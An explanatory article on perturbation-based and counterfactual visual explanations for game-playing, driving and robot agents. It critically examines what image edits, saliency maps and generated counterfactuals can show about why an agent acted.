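# Do image edits show that an agent's choice depends on an object? Perturbation-based visual explanations and how to test them

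## What an edited image is taken to show about an agent's choice

Perturbation-based visual explanations are methods for explaining AI agents that act from images, such as programs that play video games, drive cars or control robots. A neural network with a very large number of numerical weights produces the agent's behaviour, and people can seldom work out why the agent took a particular action by reading the weights. Researchers instead change the image the agent receives, which they call a perturbation, and observe how its action changes. If a car brakes when a pedestrian is in the image but drives on when the pedestrian is erased, this suggests that it braked because of the pedestrian, though researchers disagree about how strongly the comparison supports that conclusion.

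### Four edits in a racing game

Enduro is an Atari game in which the player overtakes other cars on a winding road. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked what drove a trained agent's choices at single moments in the game. They first computed a heat map of the regions that mattered most for the chosen action, then erased some of those regions and let the agent choose again. Their appendix gives four cases. The percentage is an importance score, roughly the share of the heat map's weight that lies on the thing in question.

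| What they erased | Action before | Action after | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming blue car (8.33%) | Move left | Accelerate and move left | The agent moves left to avoid the car |
| A blue car on the right (11.25%) | Accelerate | Accelerate and move right | The car may account for the accelerating |
| A blue car with which the agent is colliding (16.10%) | Move left | Accelerate and move left | The car may be the main cause of moving left |
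| Most of the race track (27.58%) | Accelerate and move right | Accelerate and move left | The track's bend to the right is the main cause of turning right |

The agent is said to go left to avoid hitting the oncoming car. With the car removed, the agent still goes left, and the only change is that it also accelerates. The edit therefore gives some support to the claim that the car kept the agent from accelerating, but none to the claim that the agent went left because of the car. The collision case has the same flaw. In the case of the car on the right, the mismatch is reversed, since the agent accelerates with or without the car, and the car seems to have prevented a move to the right.

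A person who reads "moves left to avoid the car" learns something about steering, and would expect the steering to change. More charitably, one could say that the car explains why the agent picked one action over another, since the game lists "move left" and "accelerate and move left" as separate actions among its nine, and by that list the action changed each time. Zuo and colleagues also point out that accelerating to the left might still have hit the car in the original scene.

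In another of their Enduro examples, the agent accelerates to the right, supposedly to avoid crashing into traffic on its left. When the researchers erase the cars on the left, it accelerates to the left instead. This edit changes the part of the behaviour that the explanation is about, so it is much better evidence, though several questions about it remain open.

### Policies, scores and heat maps

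The learned function that turns what an agent observes into an action is its *policy*. The Enduro policy takes in four successive frames of the game and puts out a score for each possible action. These raw scores go by the name of logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here s is the image or stack of images, z_a is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all actions b. The agent then takes the most probable action or samples one according to these probabilities.

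The scores matter because the action alone is a coarse measure: a small change in the scores can switch the action, while a large one can leave it the same. Suppose a policy gives "move left" a probability of 0.41 and "accelerate and move left" 0.39. A tiny change is enough to reverse their order, and the edit will then seem to have had a large effect. Zuo and colleagues remark that game agents often give rejected actions only slightly lower probabilities than the chosen one. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.02, an edit may cut the larger one by a third without changing the action.

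Driving systems usually output a path instead of a button press, so the natural measure of an edit's effect is a distance. The newest systems are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take in images and text and produce actions for a robot or a car. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) average the paths that Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA, predicts for the original picture, and do the same for the edited picture. They then take the mean distance in metres between corresponding points on the two average paths.

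A *saliency map*, the heat map mentioned above, is laid over the input and shows how strongly the output responds to each part of it. One common way to make one is to blur or cover a small patch, record how far the action probabilities move, and repeat this across the image, so the map summarizes many small perturbations. Zuo and colleagues instead train a second network to mark, for each action, a small set of pixels that should be enough for the agent to still choose that action when the background is painted over the rest. Both methods identify only regions of the picture, and the person looking at it supplies the name "blue car" for a bright region.

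### Two edits that run in opposite directions

The Enduro cases are examples of a *chosen edit*, in which the researcher picks the change, such as erasing one car, and measures what the agent does. Panda and colleagues did this with 210 street scenes. They used a generative model to erase the detected objects one at a time and fill each gap with plausible background, which produced 3,062 pairs of pictures. Erasing a traffic light moved the predicted path by 0.48 metres on average, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. They write that the procedure "isolates the causal effect of each object's presence".

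Sometimes the claim under test comes from the model itself. Many driving VLAs write out a reason before they act, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that such a sentence implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. They erase the object the model named and run the model again.

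To make a *counterfactual image*, the researcher first chooses an action, then uses a search or a generative model to find an image in which the agent takes it. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, define it as a minimal change to the game image that makes the policy pick a different action. In their opening example, from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots in the original image, but moves right in the altered image, where one enemy is missing.

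In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) explicitly infer the reason for an agent's choice from an edited image. Their Pacman agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, and an onlooker cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find that route. So they generate an image, as close as possible to the original, in which the agent would go right, towards the pill. The resulting image has no ghost, which they write "indicates that the agent is afraid of the ghost".

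A chosen edit and a counterfactual image support different findings, although both are called counterfactuals in the literature and both can appear as two pictures, one with the obstacle and one without, paired with two different actions. With a chosen edit, the researcher decides what to change in the picture, and the finding is the change in action. A counterfactual image is generated to change the action, so the finding is what changed in the picture.

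When a researcher chooses the edit, the test can fail. If the researcher erases the car and the action stays the same, the explanation is in some doubt. Because the test could have failed, a change in action is evidence for the explanation. But a chosen edit tests only the object somebody thought of, while a counterfactual search may find one that nobody suspected. A successful search always ends with a different action, so we learn nothing from the change in action alone. We also need to know why the search produced this particular edit. Removing the ghost may have been necessary for the agent to turn right, or several edits might have worked and this one was the easiest for the generator to draw.

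### Correlation, confounders and interventions

Researchers edit images because a record of unedited frames, even a thousand of them, can show only that the agent's steering left *correlates* with a car being near. Two things correlate when knowing one changes the odds of the other, or in symbols, when P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B). *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. A large tidal range tends to go with bright nights because the phase of the moon drives both, but altering the tide would not change the light.

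The moon's phase is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things move together although neither acts on the other. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) describes a confounder more exactly as a variable, fixed before the supposed cause acts, belonging to some smallest set of variables that must be adjusted for to remove the bias. In Enduro, a bend in the road could be a confounder. A left-hand bend might bring cars into view on the right of the screen and also make the agent steer left. Recorded play would then show the agent moving left whenever a car appears on the right, even if the car had no effect on the policy's choice.

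An *intervention* breaks such a tie by setting one thing from outside and leaving the rest of the causal process as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob and the igniter normally determine the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, regardless of the knob's position, and can then see how the flame affects the meat. Erasing a car from a picture looks like an intervention of this kind. The road still bends and the car is gone, so if the agent still steers left, it did not need the car to do so. This fits the first Enduro case well, although something other than the bend could have kept the steering the same.

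### Three steps from an edit to a reason

The everyday conclusion "it swerved because of the car" packs three claims together:

1. These pixels affect the agent's output.
2. What affected the output is the obstacle, and nothing else that matters changed along with it.
3. The agent's decision, in the world where it acts, depends directly on that obstacle.

The easiest claim to establish is that changing certain pixels changed the output. If the policy is stochastic, as many driving models are, the researcher must also check that the output doesn't vary as much between two runs on the same image.

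Concluding that the choice depends on the obstacle, rather than just on the pixels, requires a further step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw the process as a chain: the state of the game produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into scores, and the scores select the action. Editing the image changes the pixels but leaves the car in the game. Whether the edited image shows "the same scene with no car" depends on what the edit put in the car's place. As Atrey and colleagues note, changing the pixels does not guarantee a change in the game state or in the concepts people use to describe it. For example, erasing most of a race track, as in the fourth Enduro case, hardly produces a picture of a road that bends the other way.

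The edit can also remove too little. Manalu and colleagues had to discard edited street scenes in which a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights was still visible. A model could react to the glare as if the car were still there, and its unchanged path would wrongly suggest that the car had not affected its choice.

The last claim adds the word "directly" and a reference to the agent's own world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a cause is direct only relative to a list of variables. Suppose a racing agent steers by the visible edge of the road, and a car happens to cover part of that edge. The car is a direct cause of the steering if the list contains only those two variables. Once the list includes the visible edge, the car affects the steering only by hiding part of that edge. Such an agent would pass a car-erasing test even though it has no tendency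 to avoid cars.

An edit tests an agent at one moment, often under unusual conditions. Panda and colleagues gave their driving model a single still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras. This simplifies the comparison, but a driving system on the road receives video from several directions, and each action it takes affects what it sees next.

### Two things called spurious

When an explanation goes wrong, people tend to say it rested on a spurious correlation, but they may mean either of two different things.

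In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. An explanation is spurious in this sense when an observer wrongly claims that the policy uses an object. For example, after watching saliency maps for Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies light up as they approach the player. When they measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, they found at best a very weak relation between the two.

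Machine-learning researchers more often mean a fault in the model, where the policy does use the object but the object only accompanies what matters for the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this a "shortcut", and its running example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the water in the background. Some of this literature also uses "confounder" loosely for the misleading cue itself, which adds to the confusion. Bell and Wang describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to rely on a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia varied from one hospital to the next.

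If the claim about the object is false, a clean edit of that object should leave the output unchanged, and the explanation should be rejected. If the model relies on a shortcut, a clean edit of the shortcut should change the output. For example, painting out the metal token may well change the diagnosis, which would correctly show that the network depends on the token. The explanation would be true, but the network would need repair. A successful edit can therefore show that a policy uses something without showing that the policy is right to use it.

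Both faults can occur in one case. Suppose a car slows at crossings because of the painted stripes, but people say it slows for pedestrians. Their claim is false, and the stripes are a *proxy cue*, something the policy uses that tends to occur together with what people think it uses.

It is not always clear whether a strange result comes from a fault in the agent or in the explanation. In one of the 210 street scenes that Panda and colleagues examined, removing a tennis racket shifted Alpamayo 1's predicted path more than removing any other object. The model may respond to tennis rackets, which would be strange and possibly dangerous. Or the racket may have had no influence, and the path shifted because of how the gap was filled or by chance. Chance is a plausible explanation because fewer than 6% of all the objects kept their exact rank across three runs with different random seeds.

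## The view that editing the image is itself a causal experiment

Many researchers regard editing an image as a controlled experiment on the agent, in which a change in the action demonstrates a cause. *VLA-Trace* (2026), for example, covers up objects in a robot's camera image to test whether the regions highlighted by an analysis of the network's internals are "also causally required for action execution". The argument for this view is sound when the claim is about the agent's input.

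### Why an edit has no hidden common cause

A trained policy's weights are fixed, so its output depends only on its input, which the researcher chooses, and on a random draw if the policy samples its actions. If the outputs for the original and edited images differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, the edit caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The researcher can run the policy on both images as often as necessary, whereas a doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient at the same moment.

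Editing the image also deals with confounders such as the bend in the road in Enduro. When the researcher erases a car, the bend no longer determines whether the car's pixels are there. The bend still influences the steering, but it is the same in the original and edited images, so it cannot explain a difference in steering between them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the argument precise. They treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output and write the effect of setting some of those inputs as

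E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

Here f is the algorithm, Y is its output and X_T is the group of inputs the researcher sets. The symbol "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention. E is an average over the values the remaining inputs usually take. When a researcher edits a single image, the remaining inputs keep their values from that image.

Janzing and colleagues give a small example in which setting an input and observing it give different results. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so x₂ has no effect, and suppose that in the data the two inputs are always equal, being 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If we observe that x₂ = 1, we expect an output of 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as usual, the average output is 1/2, the same as without the change. They calculate that an importance score based on observation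 assigns x₂ a value of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero in these data, while a score based on setting the input assigns it zero. If x₁ is the bend in the road and x₂ is the car, the observational score would credit the car with an effect that belongs to the bend, which is the reason for editing frames instead of studying a record of them.

However, setting x₂ on its own in this example requires an input such as (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. This is harmless for the formula f = x₁, but a neural network may produce odd outputs for a combination absent from its training data. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish the true features of an object from the values entered into the algorithm, and they claim causality only for the "technical input / output system", not for anything outside the computer.

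### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied this idea to game agents. They wanted to remove information from one part of the screen while adding as little new information as possible. A grey square would have introduced edges and a colour of its own, so they used a blur:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

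I is the current frame, A(I) is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M(i, j) is a mask with its highest values at the pixel (i, j) and lower values further away. The result is the original frame, softly blurred around (i, j). If the blur falls on the ball in Pong, the ball is still there but its exact position is less certain.

They then compare the policy's raw scores, the logits z, with and without the smudge:

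S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Suppose three actions score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a smudge changes the scores to 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5. The differences are 0.6, −0.2 and 0, so S = ½ (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame, so one saliency map requires 256 smudged frames. They make a second map in the same way from the agent's estimate of its future reward.

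In the example just given, the smudge changes the scores, but the same action still has the highest score. S can also be positive when the action probabilities don't change at all. If a smudge raises all three scores by 1, S is 1.5, but the softmax gives the same probabilities as before because it depends only on the differences between scores. A region can therefore be bright on the map without affecting what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues chose raw scores over probabilities because the resulting maps were sharper.

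Their best evidence for the maps comes from a test whose right answer they knew beforehand. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame, and the brightness of these pixels encoded the action that a strong expert agent would take. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints. A control set received hint pixels with random values and had to learn from the game itself. After training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two sets in all three games, and the agents trained with real hints responded to the hint pixels.

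The control agents make this a strong test because their screens also had a row of pixels at the top. A map that simply highlighted anything unusual there would have shown no difference between the two sets of agents. The test also matters in practice, since an agent that reads its answers off the top of the screen would fail without them. But the hint was an easy case because it carried the whole answer and lay apart from everything else in the picture, whereas an obstacle in a driving scene is one influence among many and overlaps with the road behind it.

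Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading Breakout agent and a control agent, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48.4% chose the hint-reading agent and 35.5% chose the control agent. The maps helped, raising the share who correctly chose the control agent to 58.1%, but 25.8% still chose the hint-reading agent.

The maps are harder to interpret when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent, while preparing its winning shot, responded to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent was exploiting an opponent whose moves are fully predictable. That may be right, but they had blurred only the newest frame, and the agent has a memory of earlier ones. It could have worked out the ball's position from those. The experiment therefore shows only that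 the agent hardly needed the ball's pixels in that frame, not that it was ignoring the ball.

### Removing one object

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their agents play games such as Ms. Pacman by predicting a Q value for each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. A program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of them. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and calculates

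w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s is the original screen, s_o is the screen without the object and a is the action that the agent chose. If w is positive, the predicted reward falls when the object disappears, so Iyer and colleagues call it a "good" object. A negative w marks a "bad" one, such as a ghost.

The sign is an improvement over a heat map, which shows that a region matters but not in which direction. But w measures the ghost's effect on how good the agent's prospects look, which does not explain why the agent chose one action over another. Suppose that going right has a Q value of 12 and going left has 10, and that without the ghost the values are 15 and 13. Then w = −3 and the ghost counts as bad, yet the agent prefers right to left by 2 in both cases. Explaining the turn to the right requires comparing this gap with and without the ghost.

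Iyer and colleagues also tested whether people could use these maps. Forty participants watched short clips of play and judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test measures how readable the maps are, but not whether they are correct.

### Naming the object that stopped the driver

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) use removal to answer a question about people: which car or pedestrian made a human driver stop? They work with video from the Honda Research Institute's recordings of everyday driving. The procedure has four steps:

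1. Train a network to predict from the video whether the driver will "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" also covers yielding and swerving.
2. Take a clip for which "Stop" is the right answer, then detect every vehicle and pedestrian in it and track each one from frame to frame.
3. Remove one tracked object from all the frames, run the network again and note the "Go" score. Put the object back and do the same for the next one.
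4. Name the object whose removal gave the highest "Go" score.

The method selects the object whose removal from the video gives the highest "go" score, k* = argmax_k s_go(video without object k). It removes each object with a type of network layer developed for filling holes in pictures, which ignores the masked pixels and uses the pixels around them.

In a follow-up paper, *DROID*, Li, Chan and Chen (2021) kept the same rule but built a new driver model. They also used that model to compare removal with picking the object that has the highest attention weight. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that control how much one part of the input contributes to the processing of another. The table gives accuracy as the percentage of frames where the chosen object's outline matched the one marked by human annotators, averaged over ten levels of strictness.

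| How the object was chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest attention weight, 2021 model | 25.0 | 9.6 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| Removal, 2021 model | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |
| Removal, 2020 models | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The two middle rows support the experimental view because they come from the same network and differ only in how the object was chosen. Removal does clearly better for crossing and parked vehicles, a little better for pedestrians, and no better in congestion. The higher 2020 figures are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four situations in 2020 and a single model for all four in 2021.

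The rule always selects an object. Suppose the "Go" score is 0.10 for the original image, and removing each of three cars separately gives 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. The rule selects the third car, although the network still predicts "Stop" without it. Li and colleagues describe a case where this could happen, in which a driver waits behind another vehicle at a red light. Removing the vehicle may not change the prediction, because the light is still red. The correct answer might then be that no car or pedestrian is responsible, but the rule cannot return that answer. Their tests did not require it to, since they chose only situations in which the annotators had blamed a vehicle or a pedestrian. Requiring a minimum rise in the "Go" score would be an easy fix.

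Their training procedure raises another doubt. To get more varied examples, they removed random objects from "Go" scenes and kept the label "Go", assuming these objects had not mattered. They removed nothing from "Stop" scenes. The training data therefore paired removed objects only with the label "Go", and the network may have learned to favour "Go" whenever something is missing. This bias would affect all the candidates in a scene, so their ranking might still hold, but a change from "Stop" to "Go" after a removal would be weaker evidence than it appears.

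Even if the removals work perfectly, they show only what the network depends on. The question was about the driver, and nobody showed the driver the edited video. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study this gap in general in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if somebody raises the sales figure, although ice cream does not cause drowning. Under strong assumptions, they prove that changing an input changes the prediction on average if and only if that input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must faithfully reflect the causal structure, no input may be an effect of the outcome, and there must be no unobserved variables. The last assumption fails for driving, because the driver also looks in the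 mirrors, hears horns and knows the way home, while the network has only a front camera.

Cheng and colleagues call the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association-based", which seems to contradict Janzing and colleagues. The two claims are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mean an event in the world that the model predicts, while Janzing and colleagues mean the model's own output. When a policy drives the car itself, its output is the behaviour we want to explain, so the objection about ice cream does not apply. The objection does apply to Li and colleagues, who experiment on a model of a person to explain that person's behaviour.

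The human annotations add only a little evidence about what the driver responded to. Li and colleagues report that the annotators marked the closest object of the type already recorded as the cause. High accuracy therefore means that the method agrees with onlookers, who may have been wrong about the cause.

### Random masks and the Interventional Significance Score

The most developed recent version of this approach is the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Embodied Interpretability*. They study π0.5, a VLA that controls a simulated robot arm. To compute the score, they randomly hide many parts of the image at once, then estimate statistically how much each part contributed.

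The random masks come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a method for explaining image classifiers. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, the RISE score of a pixel is essentially the classifier's average output over all the masks that leave that pixel visible. Zhang and colleagues turn this around and average the damage over the masks that hide a region. For each moment they analyse, they proceed as follows:

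1. Run the policy on the unedited images and record its action a*.
2. Draw a random mask on a coarse 7-by-7 grid, in which chance decides whether each cell stays visible, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Replace the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the image, run the policy again and record the new action a_k.
4. Calculate the squared change in the action, δ_k = ‖a_k − a*‖².
5. Repeat this for N = 100 masks and average the changes for each region.

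If q is the probability that a mask hides a region, and h_ik is 1 when mask k hides region i and 0 otherwise, the score is

ISS_i = (1 / Nq) Σ_k δ_k h_ik

Zhang and colleagues define the ISS through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The squared change stands in for this divergence. If the policy's actions follow a bell curve with a fixed spread σ, the divergence between two such curves with centres μ₁ and μ₂ is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ², so the squared change is proportional to it. They acknowledge that this substitution fails when a policy has several distinct good options. If a robot can pass an object on the left or on the right, the average of the two paths leads to a collision, so the distance between averages is a poor measure of how much the policy's behaviour has changed.

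### Testing the score on two regions

To see how the score behaves, suppose an image has only two regions, A and B. Hiding A changes the action by a squared distance of 1, and hiding B does not change it. Each mask hides each region independently with probability 0.3.

| Regions hidden | Probability | Squared change in action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | 0 |
| A only | 0.21 | 1 |
| B only | 0.21 | 0 |
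| Both | 0.09 | 1 |

Every mask that hides A changes the action, so A scores (0.21 + 0.09) / 0.3 = 1. Region B has no effect on the action and should score 0, but it scores 0.09 / 0.3 = 0.3 because 30% of the masks that hide B also hide A, and hiding A changes the action.

A simple correction is to subtract the average change over the masks that leave the region visible. For A, that average is 0, so its score stays at 1. For B, it is 0.21 / 0.7 = 0.3, so its score falls to 0.

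Zhang and colleagues correctly prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof concerns the average change when a region is hidden, and the true value of that average for B is 0.3. They also argue that they can leave out the subtraction because they only need to rank the regions, and subtracting the same constant from every score does not change the ranking. In the example, A ranks above B with or without the subtraction.

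The defence fails if somebody reads the scores as amounts. Imagine ten regions of equal size, of which one matters and nine are inert background. The uncorrected scores are 1 for the region that matters and 0.3 for each of the others, so the background holds 2.7 of the total of 3.7, or 73%, even though the policy doesn't use it. The size of the offset in practice is also unclear, because in one place Zhang and colleagues call their setting of 0.3 the probability of *keeping* a region, and in another they call it the share of *masked* regions. If 0.3 is the probability of keeping a region, the inert region B scores 0.7.

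The definition of the ISS and the algorithm for computing it also use different edits. A VLA cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the definition, Zhang and colleagues replace only one patch's embedding with the average embedding from the training data. On the two-region example, this would give B a score of 0. In the algorithm, they blur the pixels of many regions at once. They recommend average embeddings because these stay close to what the network normally processes, but blurred images may not share that advantage and may disturb the network in other ways.

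### Does the score predict anything?

Zhang and colleagues use the ISS to ask whether a robot relies on the wrong things. They divide each image into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and the rest, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring parts of the image that fall in the rest:

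NMR@k = average of |H_k ∩ nuisance| / |H_k|

In the main experiment, H_k contains the top k% of pixels by ISS. If 20 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on the back wall, the ratio is 0.2. A high ratio is meant to reveal a shortcut. This version of the ratio depends only on the ranking of pixels, so the offset in the scores has little effect on it. An appendix gives another version that sums the scores, and the 73% problem fully applies to that version.

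They then ran π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar or stacking cups, with 25 attempts per task under each of five random seeds. The robot succeeded less often on tasks with a higher NMR. The correlation was strong, at −0.77, as one would expect if reliance on the background makes a robot fail.

This correlation should be treated with caution, partly because it is the best of five calculated for different values of k, although all five were negative. The 205 data points come from 41 tasks measured five times each, and many tasks had the same success rate every time, so the points provide less independent evidence than 205 separate tasks would. The correlation across tasks is itself observational. A task with small objects could be harder for the robot and also leave more of the image to count as background, which would link the two quantities even if the background never misled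 the policy. Since all the points come from one policy, the result does not show whether the NMR could be used to identify the more reliable of two robots.

Another experiment tested the score's fidelity, meaning how well it tracks what the policy responds to. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the background of 1,000 recorded episodes in three ways: by adding texture, by warping it and by blurring random patches. For each kind of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between how much the action changed and how much the saliency map changed. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the ISS, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for maps made from attention scores.

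The ISS does best in all three comparisons, but it had an advantage. It is computed from changes in the action, so one would expect it to track them. The attention scores came from the part of the network that processes images, before the instruction and the action come into play. The random patches were also the same kind of edit that the ISS uses. The figures still support the conclusion that attention scores are a poorer guide to a policy's behaviour than direct experiments on its input, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for drivers.

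These experiments are slow, since one map made with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, while a single run of the policy takes 0.079 seconds. Some researchers therefore compute a faster map from the network's internals and use masking only to check it. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) do this for robot policies in *GRAF-VLA*. They hide the regions that their map ranks highest and measure how much the action changes and how often the robot still completes its task. They also hide random regions of the same total size. Hiding the highest-ranked regions has a far larger effect, so the amount of the picture hidden does not explain the effect by itself. This control would improve most of the experiments described above.

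### From the input back to the obstacle

All these methods can establish the first of the three claims in "it swerved because of the car", which is that these pixels affect the agent's output. Researchers can be certain of this because they edit the image independently of the scene. To conclude that the car itself affected the choice, they therefore need a separate argument that the edited image is what the camera would have shown without the car, and that the agent reacted to the car's absence and not to the smudge or patch left in its place.

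Even when the claim is only about pixels, an edit that doesn't change the agent's choice can be misleading. If two pedestrians are each enough to make a car stop, the car will still stop when either one is erased, although it does respond to pedestrians.

Most of these experiments also end after a single output, while an agent in use keeps acting and sees the results. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) replaced one kind of input, such as the camera image, during one phase of a simulated robot's task, then let the robot continue. Across 30 tasks, this procedure identified the information needed for success more faithfully than the immediate change in the action did. In some runs, the robot's arm never returned to its original path, but later inputs still allowed it to complete the task. An edit can therefore change an action considerably but have little effect on the final outcome.

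## The view that a minimal, realistic counterfactual image names the cause

An agent may react to the smudge or patch that an edit leaves behind, so supporters of counterfactual images try to avoid such damage. They look for the realistic scene most similar to the original in which the agent would act differently, and conclude that the choice depended on whatever disappeared or moved. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *OCTET* that a user who compares the two images can infer "which elements were essential for the model to come to its decision".

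The counterfactual scene has to be realistic because the smallest change that alters a network's output is often a pattern of noise too faint for people to see, which explains nothing to them. It also has to be close to the original, since otherwise any scene that alters the output would qualify, and most of the differences would be irrelevant.

Such a picture can also be more informative than a heat map. Zemni and colleagues point out that a heat map may show that a traffic light matters to a driving model, but not whether its colour does. A picture in which the light has turned from red to green shows that the colour matters.

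### Three ways to draw the nearest scene

Olson and colleagues start by splitting a trained Atari policy into two parts. The first part, A, condenses the game image s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second turns this list into action probabilities, π(z). The space of all such lists is a *latent space*. They then train several more networks around the policy, whose weights stay fixed:

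1. An encoder, E, condenses the image into only 16 numbers. An opposing network, the discriminator, tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
2. A generator, G, redraws the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the encoder has removed most of what reveals the action, the generator must get that information from the probabilities.
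3. A further encoder and decoder, E_w and D_w, translate z into a smoother latent space and back, so that a small step in it leads to an internal state the agent could plausibly have.

To find a scene for a new action a′, they search this smoother space for the point z_w that minimizes

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term keeps the point close to the agent's current internal state, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The generator then produces an image from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

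"Minimal" therefore refers to a distance inside the agent's network, not to the number of objects that change. The generator receives only the new probabilities from the search, which in Space Invaders are six numbers. It fills in the rest from what it learned about scenes that go with such probabilities. Olson and colleagues tried also giving it the new internal state, but the pictures were no better, so they kept the simpler design.

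Huber and colleagues treat the problem as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train one generator to turn a frame from any group into a frame from any other. A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to guess the action that belongs to a frame. The generator does well if its picture passes for real and the discriminator guesses a′. It must also be able to translate the picture back, with an error of

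‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

where a is the original action. The method needs only a record of the agent's play, not its internal numbers. But the error term doesn't limit the change directly, since even a large change costs nothing if the generator can undo it.

For street scenes, Zemni and colleagues use a generator that builds each picture from 40 "blobs", which learn without labels to stand for separate elements such as a car or a stretch of road. Blob k has a list φ_k for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and a list ψ_k for its appearance. The search minimizes

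L(M(G(φ, ψ)), y) + λ Σ_k (‖φ_k − φ_k^q‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k^q‖₁)

M is the model being explained, and y is the decision the researcher wants. L measures how far M is from that decision, and q marks the values for the original picture. Summing absolute differences favours solutions that leave most blobs unchanged. A user can also restrict the search to positions, appearance or one object.

An advantage of this design is that every candidate picture is tested on M itself. Zemni and colleagues also require M's decision to stay the same when the scene is rebuilt from blobs, before any edit. Otherwise, a change caused by the rebuilding could be wrongly attributed to the edit. However, M in their driving experiments only classifies whether a car could go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, and does not drive the car.

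### Diffusion models and other successors

Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use them for counterfactual images. DiME adds noise to the original image, then removes the noise while steering each step towards the desired decision.

DiME often changes the whole picture, which makes it hard to see which changes mattered. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the changes at each step to the pixels where the classifier is most sensitive, the top 10% in street scenes. Its edited pictures changed the decision between "forward" and "slow down" every time on two sets of street scenes, and it runs more than 30 times faster than DiME.

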